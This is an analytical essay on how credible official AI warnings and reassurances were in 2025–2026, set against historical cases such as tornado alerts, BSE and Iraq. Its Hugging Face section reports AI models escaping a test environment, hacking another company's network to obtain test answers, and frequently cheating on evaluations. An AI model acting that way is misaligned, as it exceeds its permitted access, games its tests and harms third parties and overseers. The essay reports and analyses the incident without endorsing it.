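Officials can give reasons when they reassure the public, as they can when they warn it. A doctor might tell a patient that a lump is probably harmless because a scan showed only fluid, and ask her to come back if it grows. She can take the scan to a second doctor, and she knows what would change the first one's mind. If he tells her that she has been reading too many health websites, she learns nothing about the lump. He may still be right, but he has no easy way to correct himself if he is wrong. British ministers who had insisted that beef was safe faced the same problem when scientists linked BSE, or mad cow disease, to human deaths.

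US and British officials gave both kinds of reassurance about AI in 2025 and 2026. Sacks gave both himself.

### Sacks and the "doomers"

On 9 August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, he meant the prediction that one leading model would start improving itself and quickly leave every rival behind. Sacks argued that the best models had similar test scores and that their developers kept overtaking one another. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, and cheaper open-source models, which customers can adapt and control themselves, offered most of the same capability. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes his admission that "this could change".

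Anyone could check Sacks's reasons, but they support a narrower conclusion than he drew. Close competition is evidence that no single company or model is taking control. It provides little evidence about whether several companies might each build something they can't control, or whether criminals might misuse any of their models. Competition could make both dangers worse if companies skip tests to keep up. Sacks also called predictions wrong, but many were about later years, and he could say only that those had not come true yet.

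The narrower conclusion has held up. Matishak and Martin reported that in December 2026 the US agencies attributed the discoveries about encryption to multiple AI companies, as we would expect if no company had pulled far ahead. But those discoveries show that competition between companies doesn't stop their models from creating new risks.

### Does funding explain public distrust?

In November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said a few billionaires had funded, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on research by Weiss-Blatt, one of the critics of the "AI technopanic". She had mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict rules or a pause, and traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors. The largest donor by far was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin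 Moskovitz. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had changed opinion, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

The $1 billion exists, and messages can change minds, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction did. But Weiss-Blatt counted money for studying and reducing existential risk, not an advertising budget, and Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy also funded technical safety research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

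People's worries also differ from those the donors are best known for. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, the movement many of the donors belong to, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. His impression is weak evidence by itself, but surveys support it. Most voters see AI as a threat to American workers, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about existential risk motivated people least. If a campaign about extinction had created the distrust, we would expect extinction to be the main fear.

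Sacks could reply that talk of extinction makes people uneasy about AI in general, and that they then attach the unease to something familiar, like their job. Consistent with this, extinction headlines also raised concern about immediate harms in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment. But the effect was small, and people have other reasons to worry about their jobs, such as employers announcing cuts because of AI.

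The comparison with China is weak evidence too. The two countries differ in their politics, press and recent economic history, and some people in China may hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, reports that Sacks himself told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that optimism about AI was much lower in Western countries generally. A campaign could lower optimism in several countries, but so could many other causes. Worry about AI is also bipartisan in the United States. Bove notes that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted more limits on data centers, and that members of both parties on a House committee saw risks in exposing children to AI.

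To measure how much of the distrust the campaign caused, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, record which warnings each person saw and whether AI had affected their work or school, and check which came before the worry. Sacks cited no such study. The available evidence suggests that funding amplified some fears, particularly of extinction, but not that it produced most of the distrust.

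Even if funded warnings had caused the public's fears, the fears might be justified. Public campaigns also persuaded many people to wear seat belts. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential but posed "some unprecedented risks", and Sacks's claim about who paid for the warnings doesn't address whether those risks are real. At Davos, Sacks supported his reassurance with a threat, treating worry about AI as a danger in itself. He feared that a "fit of pessimism" would produce so many state laws that "we could lose the AI race". This doesn't seem to have calmed voters, most of whom said in October 2026 that the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

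### The Hugging Face breach

Sacks had also argued in August 2025 that people would stay in charge of AI. He wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own goals and that people had to give them detailed instructions and check their work. An accident in July 2026 tested this argument.

That month Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging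 Face to get the answers to the test.

OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to share more when it finished investigating. A day earlier, it had said that a different unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

The public therefore learned about the breach from the two companies involved. Hugging Face could describe the intrusion because it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but only OpenAI could explain how its test had gone wrong. Neither Axios nor *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a government official about the breach. Vance's and Trump's statements about AI in September don't show that it had changed their minds. The "self-policing" that Trump wanted would leave companies to report such accidents themselves.

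Sacks's point about goals held up after the incident. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who has studied the race argument, told Nolan that the models never abandoned the goal OpenAI had set. They pursued it in a way nobody expected. Sacks had offered his point as reassurance, but it was not very reassuring, because a system can break rules while pursuing the goal it was given, just as a courier might run a red light to deliver a parcel on time. Nobody checked the models' work, either, before they reached another company's systems.

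The incident was also less alarming than some retellings suggest. The models ran without their usual safeguards, Ó hÉigeartaigh saw no sign that they had tried to mislead their users, and OpenAI could still identify them and control access to them. Losing track of a model that had copied itself elsewhere would be more serious. But Bengio saw the breach as part of a trend, and told Nolan that recent models cheat and break rules more often than earlier ones. METR, the nonprofit testing group, had been unable to assess GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities confidently because the model tried to cheat so often.

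People who had been arguing about hypothetical escapes now had a real one to discuss. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted outsiders to see more of what happens inside AI companies before something goes wrong. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that no company could make AI safe "working in secret" and that every defender should have broad access to AI. This view also suits Hugging Face's business, which is sharing models. OpenAI said that models with these abilities could help security teams find weaknesses first. Members of the public in Engagious's focus groups also found the incident convincing, more so than executives' warnings.

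### Will AI take people's jobs?

In the same August 2025 post, Sacks wrote that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". He argued that models needed too much human help to replace workers. He also said the adage that you won't lose your job to AI but to someone who uses AI better than you was proving true.

That saying could be true even if AI led to very large job losses. If one accountant with AI can do the work of three, and the firm has no more work to offer, two accountants lose their jobs to a colleague, and total employment falls by as much as if software had replaced them directly. The argument about human help was stronger, but it depended on what models could do at the time. Less than a year later, OpenAI's models carried out a long series of actions at Hugging Face without anyone directing each step.

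Some contrary evidence already existed when Sacks wrote. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas that found a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates". But one month's figures can't show a trend, and "technological updates" could cover much more than AI. Employers may also prefer to blame new technology for cuts they would have made anyway. Economists at the Federal Reserve thought AI would most likely raise workers' productivity significantly, though perhaps only temporarily. Higher productivity can lead to more jobs if demand grows, or to fewer if it doesn't.

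In 2026 the weakness was in office work. The headline of a May article by Roytburg described a job market "healing for everyone—except in the office". We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing office workers, because current models mostly do work done at a computer. But it could also appear if companies had hired too many office staff in earlier years, or if high interest rates had hurt the industries that employ them.

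Layoff figures alone can miss AI's effect on jobs. Suppose a company has 100 office staff, ten leave each year, and it uses AI instead of replacing them. After two years it has about 80 staff and has laid off nobody. Most of the people who lose out are applicants who never got an interview and don't know whether AI was the reason. A better test would compare office jobs that AI does well with office jobs it does badly in the same industry and period. If hiring fell much further in the first group, overhiring and interest rates would be less likely explanations.

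Sacks's claim still stands if "apocalyptic" means mass unemployment, because the job market is recovering outside offices. If the claim means that office workers had little to fear, there is now less reason to believe it. Like Sanders's warning about jobs, it is hard to disprove, because Sacks didn't say how many job losses, or by what date, would prove him wrong.

### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a series of technical failures disrupted email, flights, banking and government systems in the United States. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026) report companies' and officials' explanations.

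| Date | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace tools | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours | Work to replace copper wire with fiber-optic cable flooded an older system with data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's systems, which delayed payments | A software bug |
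| 17 November | Apple's app store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | An NSA network for classified information | Scheduled maintenance |

Officials wanted to dispel suspicion that the outages were an attack on the country. On 18 November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that "based on what we know today" the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. He said they were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, but added that the timing should raise questions and that "the American people should ask us these questions" (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*).

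Clayton gave a cause, said his conclusion reflected current knowledge, and treated the worry as reasonable, so he could have revised his statement later without much embarrassment. Secretary of State Marco Rubio left himself less room for revision when he said that the outages had "nothing to do with a hostile actor or another country". He acknowledged that they were "unsettling" and said each had a different cause. Trump described his own mood, not the evidence, when he said that the outages did not worry him.

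The different causes in the table are good evidence against a coordinated attack, but most of these accounts came from the organizations that had failed. Some analysts told ABC News that the official explanation was plausible. Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University, complained that "no one has fully explained anything" and that information had arrived in "dribs and drabs". An independent investigator, such as the Cyber Safety Review Board, which some lawmakers wanted to revive, could have compared the organizations' records.

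AI did play an indirect part in at least one failure. In October, AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organizations hurried to install the fixes. Clayton told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" afterwards, including the NSA's. The agency's own phrase, "scheduled routine maintenance", did not suggest urgency, but both accounts can be true if staff installed the fixes during a scheduled session. Arun Sundararajan, also of New York University, told ABC News that people had become dramatically better at detecting flaws but not equally fast at correcting them.

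AI had something to do with at least one of the outages, but it would be wrong to blame it for all of them. The aviation failure began with a cable replacement, and Microsoft said that its outage did not come from AI.

The officials' claim that the outages were not linked is true in the sense that nobody caused them deliberately, which is what officials had been asked about. The outages may still have had a common cause. Hurried repairs to old systems might explain at least some of the failures, and those repairs will continue for as long as AI keeps finding flaws. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) similarly calls it "the scary part" that the outages weren't attacks.

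The reassurance did not calm everyone. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that the outages set off a burst of panic buying, and a Fortune headline said that even officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had withdrawn extra cash. Those people may still have believed Clayton, since cash is useful when card payments fail, whether the cause is a foreign hacker or a bad update.

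On 24 November reporters revealed that hackers had broken into an unclassified CIA system. The breach was separate from the outages, so it didn't contradict what officials had said about them. But anyone who remembered officials as saying "there have been no cyberattacks" would have felt misled. By 25 November, the government and the companies still said they had no evidence that an attack had caused the outages or that the failures were connected. Nothing has disproved the claim that the outages were not an attack, but the broader claim that they were unconnected needs the kind of investigation that Dhar's complaint implies.

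### Weaknesses in encryption

The encryption statements of early December confused people partly because they concerned two different things. On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, which protects against future quantum computers. The US agencies' announcement two days later was about unpublished discoveries affecting encryption already in use, so an official could be worried about those discoveries while being completely calm about the lattice research.

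| Date | Who spoke | Assessment of the threat | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Anthropic's published research does not threaten post-quantum encryption | Keep to the existing timetable |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | The unpublished discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" | The NSA separately told the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" |
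| 3 December | NCSC | The unpublished discovery is new and valid, but there is "no immediate threat" | Treat the existing deadlines as compulsory |
| 3 December | NIST | Anthropic's research does not shake its confidence in its post-quantum standards | Speed up, starting with high-risk systems |

*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the NCSC had dismissed a threat to encryption, and a day later another story reported that it had confirmed one. Both stories were accurate, but someone who saw only the headlines could have been misled. NIST's statement could mislead readers in the same way. Soghoian noted that its expression of confidence seemed to cover only Anthropic's published work, and that it named no algorithms and did not appear to address the private discoveries.

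Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, gave the fullest reassurance (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He expected the discovery to remain a matter for national security, not something criminals could exploit, and said people generally need not worry about their bank accounts. He added that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and that people whose devices update automatically would get it without doing anything. But he would not say which algorithms were affected or whether the threat involved quantum computers.

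He therefore gave people reasons and something to do, though outsiders could check only some of the reasons. His prediction about criminals is the least certain. Several AI companies had made similar discoveries in a short time, so other developers may find the same weaknesses, including some who won't report them to a government. Whether criminals could then use them depends on how much skill and computing power an attack needs, which the agencies have not disclosed.

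Britain's agreement with the United States also adds less evidence than it seems to. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office accepted the NSA's assessment that the risk could be serious but was neither imminent nor pervasive. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Unless British experts tested the discovery themselves, the two governments' assessments rest on a single source. Whitehouse said the discovery was valid, which suggests that British experts may have tested it, but he did not describe any test.

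### Why hurry if there is no immediate threat?

How soon an organization must start replacing its encryption depends on how long the replacement takes and how long its secrets must last. Suppose a ministry needs four years to replace its encryption, and its files must stay secret for ten. A file it sends just before the change must stay secret until 14 years from now. If an enemy who has been storing the ministry's messages learns to read them 13 years from now, some of those files will be exposed. If the ministry finishes in two years, its last vulnerable file must stay secret only until 12 years from now, a year before the enemy can read it. The ministry should therefore hurry, even though nobody will be able to read its stored messages for more than a decade.

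The two governments disagreed about how much to hurry. The NCSC called for "urgent action" but did not change its timetable, under which organizations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said the discovery should end any idea that the deadlines "are more optional than they were intended to be". NIST, by contrast, promised to publish a faster timetable for retiring older encryption. British officials may have thought their deadlines were already early enough, or they may have judged the discovery less serious.

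Without more detail, experts offered their own interpretations, and most readers had no way to tell which were guesses. Soghoian collected the reactions. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that the company had been briefed and that the matter was serious. He advised people to assume that both of the main methods behind today's web encryption were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the announcements and called the move a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, passed on a source's claim that one widely used method was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people.

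Too much alarm would also have been dangerous. Soghoian feared that panic would push organizations into replacing encryption without enough planning or testing, and cited the aviation failure as an example of what a network change can do. After November, officials had good reason to ask for speed without causing panic. Withholding technical details may also have protected people while engineers prepared repairs. But the agencies could have said which kinds of users were at risk, or when they expected to publish more, without helping an attacker.

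As of early December, nothing public contradicts the reassurance. Geller reported that even the experts who urged calm advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly. Outsiders may learn more from NIST's revised timetable than from any statement so far. If it gives one method a much earlier retirement date than the others, that will be a strong clue about which one worries the government.

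## Evidence from earlier official warnings and reassurances

We can't yet say whether most of the official claims about AI in 2026 were right, but we do know the outcomes of many older warnings and reassurances. Researchers have measured how people responded to repeated tornado and terrorism warnings. Other cases, such as the Iraq war and mad cow disease, happened only once, so they show how much harm a bad claim can do but not how often bad claims cause such harm.

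### Do false alarms make people ignore tornado warnings?

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). This makes these warnings a good place to test whether false alarms teach people to ignore officials.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After allowing for other influences, such as how strong the tornado was and how much notice people had, it found that a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. But false alarms weren't randomly distributed, so areas with many of them may also have been more dangerous in ways the analysis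 missed.

In the summer of 2016, Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most people, and matched each person to five years of warnings in their county. Contrary to expectation, people in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they had acted on a warning, for example by going to a safe place. By a rough calculation from the published results, a one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm ratio is unlikely to have cut the odds of acting by more than about 8%. However, the analysis held constant how accurate people thought the alerts were. If false alarms discourage people by making alerts seem inaccurate, that adjustment would have hidden some of the effect.

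Most people in the survey didn't know how often the warnings were wrong. On average, they guessed that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, but the true figure for their counties was about 87%. People in counties with higher false alarm rates did not guess higher. After a false alarm, people felt more relieved and grateful than angry. 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, although 44% said they would be more critical of it.

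### An experiment with icy roads

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran a laboratory study in which they could control how many false alarms people saw. The fullest account is in LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). Students played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to salt the roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Salting was therefore cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

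A computer program advised most of the students. For some, it recommended salting when the chance of freezing was only 10%, which produced many false alarms. For others, the threshold was 20%, 30% or 40%. The table gives the results for the students who received advice. A compliance score of 1 means that their decisions matched the advice no more often than the decisions of students without it would have done by chance.

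| Program advised salting at | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust (1–6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 warnings (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 warnings (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 warnings (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 warnings (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust was lowest where false alarms were most common, but it varied by less than half a point on a six-point scale. Compliance was highest where false alarms were moderately common. The program that warned only when the chance of freezing reached 40% gave the fewest false alarms, but it missed most of the freezing nights, and students paid it little attention. An agency that warns less often to protect its reputation may therefore still lose influence.

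Telling people the odds helped more than reducing false alarms. LeClerc found that among students whose program advised salting at a 20% chance of freezing, those who also saw the probability made better decisions and had a compliance score of 1.20, compared with 1.11 for those who saw only the advice. Raising the threshold to 30%, which slightly reduced false alarms, made no significant difference. Similarly, in the vaccine experiment from the pandemic, giving a numerical range protected some of the government's credibility.

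### Why the weather studies disagree

The students saw the result of every warning immediately, so they could learn how reliable the program was. The survey respondents clearly had not learned this about their local forecasters. But this difference can't be the whole explanation. Lim and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 804 people, which found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, even though they also misjudged the false alarm ratio. People may become slower to react without being able to say how many false alarms they have experienced.

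The studies also measured different things. Tornado deaths depend heavily on the minority who don't take shelter. A survey can't include those who died, and it relies on respondents remembering what they did. The casualty study covered the whole country up to 2004, before mobile phones began to carry emergency alerts, while the survey covered one region in 2016.

The studies suggest that false alarms probably do some harm, but that people tolerate a lot of them. Even when three out of four warnings are false, many people still go to their basements.

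### Terror alerts and presidential approval

Officials may also gain politically, and immediately, from the warnings they give. Robb Willer, then a graduate student at Cornell University, looked for this effect in the terror alerts that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004) reported that he compared alerts covered by the *Washington Post* between February 2001 and May 2004 with Gallup polls from the same period, and found that President George W. Bush's approval ratings tended to rise after an alert.

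This kind of correlation can't show that the alerts caused the rise, because the same event can prompt an alert and improve a president's ratings. Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, found a likely example. Their surveys, mostly in Michigan, happened to be under way during six alerts or similar warnings, so they could compare people interviewed just before each one with people interviewed in the six days after. Bush's approval clearly rose after only one, on 17 March 2003, the day he gave Saddam Hussein an ultimatum before invading Iraq. People were probably rallying behind a president going to war. The other warnings raised the share of people concerned about an attack by about five percentage points, and the effect was gone within a week. Some of these comparisons used few interviews, so they could have missed a small gain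 in approval.

Whitaker, in *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals* (2012), found that alerts were more common when Bush's approval was low, and took this as evidence that political strategy influenced them. If alerts did tend to come when approval was low, Willer's correlation between alerts and later rises in approval is harder to interpret, because an unusually low rating often recovers without an alert.

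Willer and Nick Adams later avoided these problems by running an experiment, reported in *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates* (2008). They randomly assigned 1,282 Americans to read either two unrelated news articles or the same two plus a third, in which officials warned of a possible attack on the scale of September 11. The warning made people more concerned about homeland security but did not change which candidate they preferred overall. Among political moderates, it reduced support for John McCain, the candidate closest to Bush on terrorism, possibly by reminding them of a war they had come to dislike.

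Fear seems to help leaders only while people trust the leaders' solution. Soon after the 2001 attacks, 93% of Americans who were very concerned about terrorism approved of Bush, compared with 76% of those who were not concerned at all. By spring 2004, his approval in Michigan was 29% among the very concerned and 59% among those not concerned at all. Davis and Silver saw no sign that people had tired of terrorism alerts, since the last two they measured caused some of the largest jumps in concern.

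Like terror alerts, government warnings about AI can rest on secret intelligence and come from people trying to win elections. But the terror alerts came soon after Americans had seen thousands of people die in a terrorist attack, and no AI disaster has given them a comparable reason to rally behind a leader. Most voters also think the Trump administration takes AI's risks too lightly, so an alarming speech might remind them of that, as the terror warning reminded moderates of Iraq.

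### The missile gap

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles by mid-1960 or mid-1961. In February 1960 it predicted 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, and in September 1961 it put the actual number at 10 to 25, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the true number of missiles as four. Analysts had good evidence of Soviet missile tests but very little about production. A draft briefing from 1961 called that evidence "fragmentary and equivocal" and said the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the threat was so important and defense planners needed figures. They also decided, correctly, that a lack of evidence of deployed missiles did not mean there were none, but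 this made the estimate hard to disprove.

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the estimates as "reasonable, although erroneous". The agency is judging itself, but by the evidence test it has a fair case, at least for analysts who said how little they knew. Politicians were less careful. John F. Kennedy, then running for president, "consistently mischaracterized" the balance of missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The false alarm did him little harm, since he won the election, but it may have hurt later officials more. Wohlstetter (1974) complained of a lasting myth that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces, when it had underestimated future Soviet weapons deployments for much longer than the missile gap lasted. He doesn't prove that the missile gap caused the myth, but it could plausibly have contributed.

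The missile gap is the closest precedent for the race argument about AI, since both concern how far ahead a secretive rival might be. The missile question was easier to settle because satellites could photograph launch sites, but they can't show what an AI model is able to do.

### Iraq

The US and British governments justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly by claiming that it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s. But the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the nuclear claim in a classified assessment in October 2002. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq the next month and had found no stockpiles by the time of the invasion. Later searches found no active weapons programs. Kaufmann found that few Americans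 who had believed the claims changed their minds in the first year. Even so, the damage to credibility lasted. In August 2013, after a chemical attack in Syria, British members of parliament voted 285 to 272 against supporting military action in principle. Prime Minister David Cameron told them that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. UN inspectors later confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin. Some members would have voted no anyway for fear of another war, but the case suggests that one government's false alarm can make the public doubt another government, led by a different party, ten years later.

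Claims that a rival has a dangerous AI model, or that a foreign group has misused one, also depend on intelligence that the public can't see. Iraq was unusual because the invasion allowed investigators to search the country. Investigators are unlikely to get similar access to a Chinese AI laboratory.

### Mad cow disease

British ministers made the opposite mistake over BSE, insisting for years that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans, in whom it causes a fatal brain disease called variant CJD. By the time an official inquiry reported in October 2000, variant CJD had probably killed about 80 people and BSE had cost taxpayers more than £5 billion, according to The Telegraph.

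The BSE inquiry found that the government had not lied. It had believed that the risk to humans was remote and was preoccupied with preventing an overreaction. Ministers and officials had also wanted to protect beef exports, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*. But the inquiry concluded that the "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". The public felt betrayed in 1996, and confidence in government statements about risk became "a further casualty of BSE", as the minister told parliament (Hansard, 2000).

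Ministers were more accurate about the size of the risk than their reputation suggests. Variant CJD eventually killed fewer than 200 people in Britain, out of a population of about 60 million. But ministers had called beef safe, and the 1996 announcement contradicted them. If they had said that the risk was probably remote but that scientists couldn't rule it out, the announcement would still have been frightening, but it would have been consistent with what they had said. The reassurance also gave the people enforcing the safety rules less reason to be strict. The inquiry found that officials had not explained the possible danger to humans even to them.

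The inquiry's conclusion about lost confidence was based on judgment rather than measurement, and trust in the government may have fallen for other reasons too. The inquiry cleared ministers of lying, but one member of parliament said in a debate (Hansard, 2001) that farmers and victims' families felt "bitterly betrayed" and that ministers' answers had been misleading, intentionally or not. According to the Health Foundation, the inquiry recommended that governments take reasonable precautions even against unlikely risks and be open about them.

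BSE resembles AI more closely than tornadoes do, because the science was uncertain, harm could appear years after exposure, and the government wanted the industry to succeed. The US agencies' statement on encryption left them freer to change their position than British ministers were after calling beef safe, but the agencies published less of their reasoning.

### The year-2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, governments warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more worldwide on repairs. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the warnings had been hype.

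The Y2K bug was a real danger, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail. Even before 2000, some shops' payment terminals rejected cards that expired that year. People still dispute how much of the spending was necessary. Skeptics point out that Italy and Russia prepared much less than the United States and had few serious problems. This comparison is useful but imperfect, because countries that started late could use repairs that others had already paid for, and some relied less on computers. The most reasonable conclusion is that repairs prevented serious failures, but that some of the money was spent on systems that would have worked without them.

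Replacing today's encryption could lead to the same dispute. The agencies could prepare by publishing examples of the weakness once that is safe. But the year-2000 problem is a poor model for warnings about superintelligence, because engineers knew the fault, the repair and the date. They could also set a computer's clock forward to see the fault in advance, but they can't use that test to see what a future AI system will do.

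### Why AI warnings are harder to judge

The counties in the tornado survey averaged about 12 or 13 warnings in five years, and people could usually tell within an hour or so whether a tornado had come. A forecaster therefore soon has a record that outsiders can check. An official may warn of an AI catastrophe only a few times in a career, about events that could be decades away. Listeners who never learn how a warning turned out can't revise their trust as they would in the model of false alarms and belief, so they have to rely on what they already thought of the speaker.

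Many people will rely on party loyalty to decide whether to believe official warnings about AI. Tornadoes threaten Democrats and Republicans alike, and neither party gains much from a tornado warning. But Democrats and Republicans have already switched positions on whether they trust the government to regulate AI, and a president's opponents may suspect that his AI warnings are meant to win votes or help a favored company.

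False alarms also differ in how much harm they do. A family that shelters for half an hour loses little, which may be why so many people felt grateful afterwards. A ban on advanced AI could cost companies billions of dollars and delay useful medicines. People who lost a job or a treatment to a needless ban would probably be less forgiving. They would also find it harder to show that the ban was needless.

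Some AI warnings are easier to check. Agencies regularly tell organizations to fix specific software flaws, and AI is finding more of them. Investigators can often learn within months whether attackers exploited a given flaw. A security agency could publish how many of its urgent warnings proved justified and how many serious attacks it missed, much as the weather service records its correct tornado warnings, false alarms and missed tornadoes. A good record on software flaws would not prove that the agency was right about superintelligence, but it would give people a basis other than party loyalty for judging the agency.

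## What happened to AI policy after the alarms

A warning about AI can change policy whether or not it proves right. Critics of alarm think it leads to bad laws or discredits good ones, while its defenders think it prompts governments to build institutions they later need. Both sides can find examples from 2023 to 2026, when politicians gave many warnings and governments announced many policies.

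But the order of events is weak evidence of cause. If a police chief warns of burglaries in May and the council puts up street lights in June, the warning may have persuaded the council, or the council may have already ordered the lights in March. It helps to know whether the policy was already under way, what reasons policymakers gave for it, and what happened in other places that received the same warning. Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings.

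### The 2023 summit and its institutes

On 26 October 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a speech that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. He added that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he told people not to lose sleep over it. He also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

The following week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

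The British institute grew out of a taskforce on AI models to which the government had promised £100 million months before the summit, so the summit did not create it. The US government announced its own institute at the summit, two days after Biden signed his main order on AI, so the summit may have had more effect on when the institute was announced than on the decision to create it. The summit probably did more to involve companies and other governments. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, and ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of testing institutes.

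The British and American institutes then fared very differently. Britain's, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), studied more than 30 frontier models in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By late 2026 its US counterpart was much smaller and no longer published its research. Both institutes grew out of the same warnings, so the warnings can't explain the difference. Both countries also changed their governing party in 2024, but Britain's new government kept investing in its institute, while the Trump administration showed less interest.

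### From safety to security

At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, Vance said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's joint statement. When Britain renamed its institute days later, ministers said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech.

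Warnings about AI may not have caused the backlash that Vance's remark suggests. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Republicans would probably have made those objections even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Trump also won the 2024 election mainly on issues other than AI.

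States kept passing AI laws after the change in Washington. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the administration's effort to remove obstacles to winning the AI race, from its July 2025 action plan to a December 2025 executive order and its March 2026 recommendations to Congress. If exaggerated warnings had turned Americans in general against AI safety, we would expect state legislators to have lost interest too.

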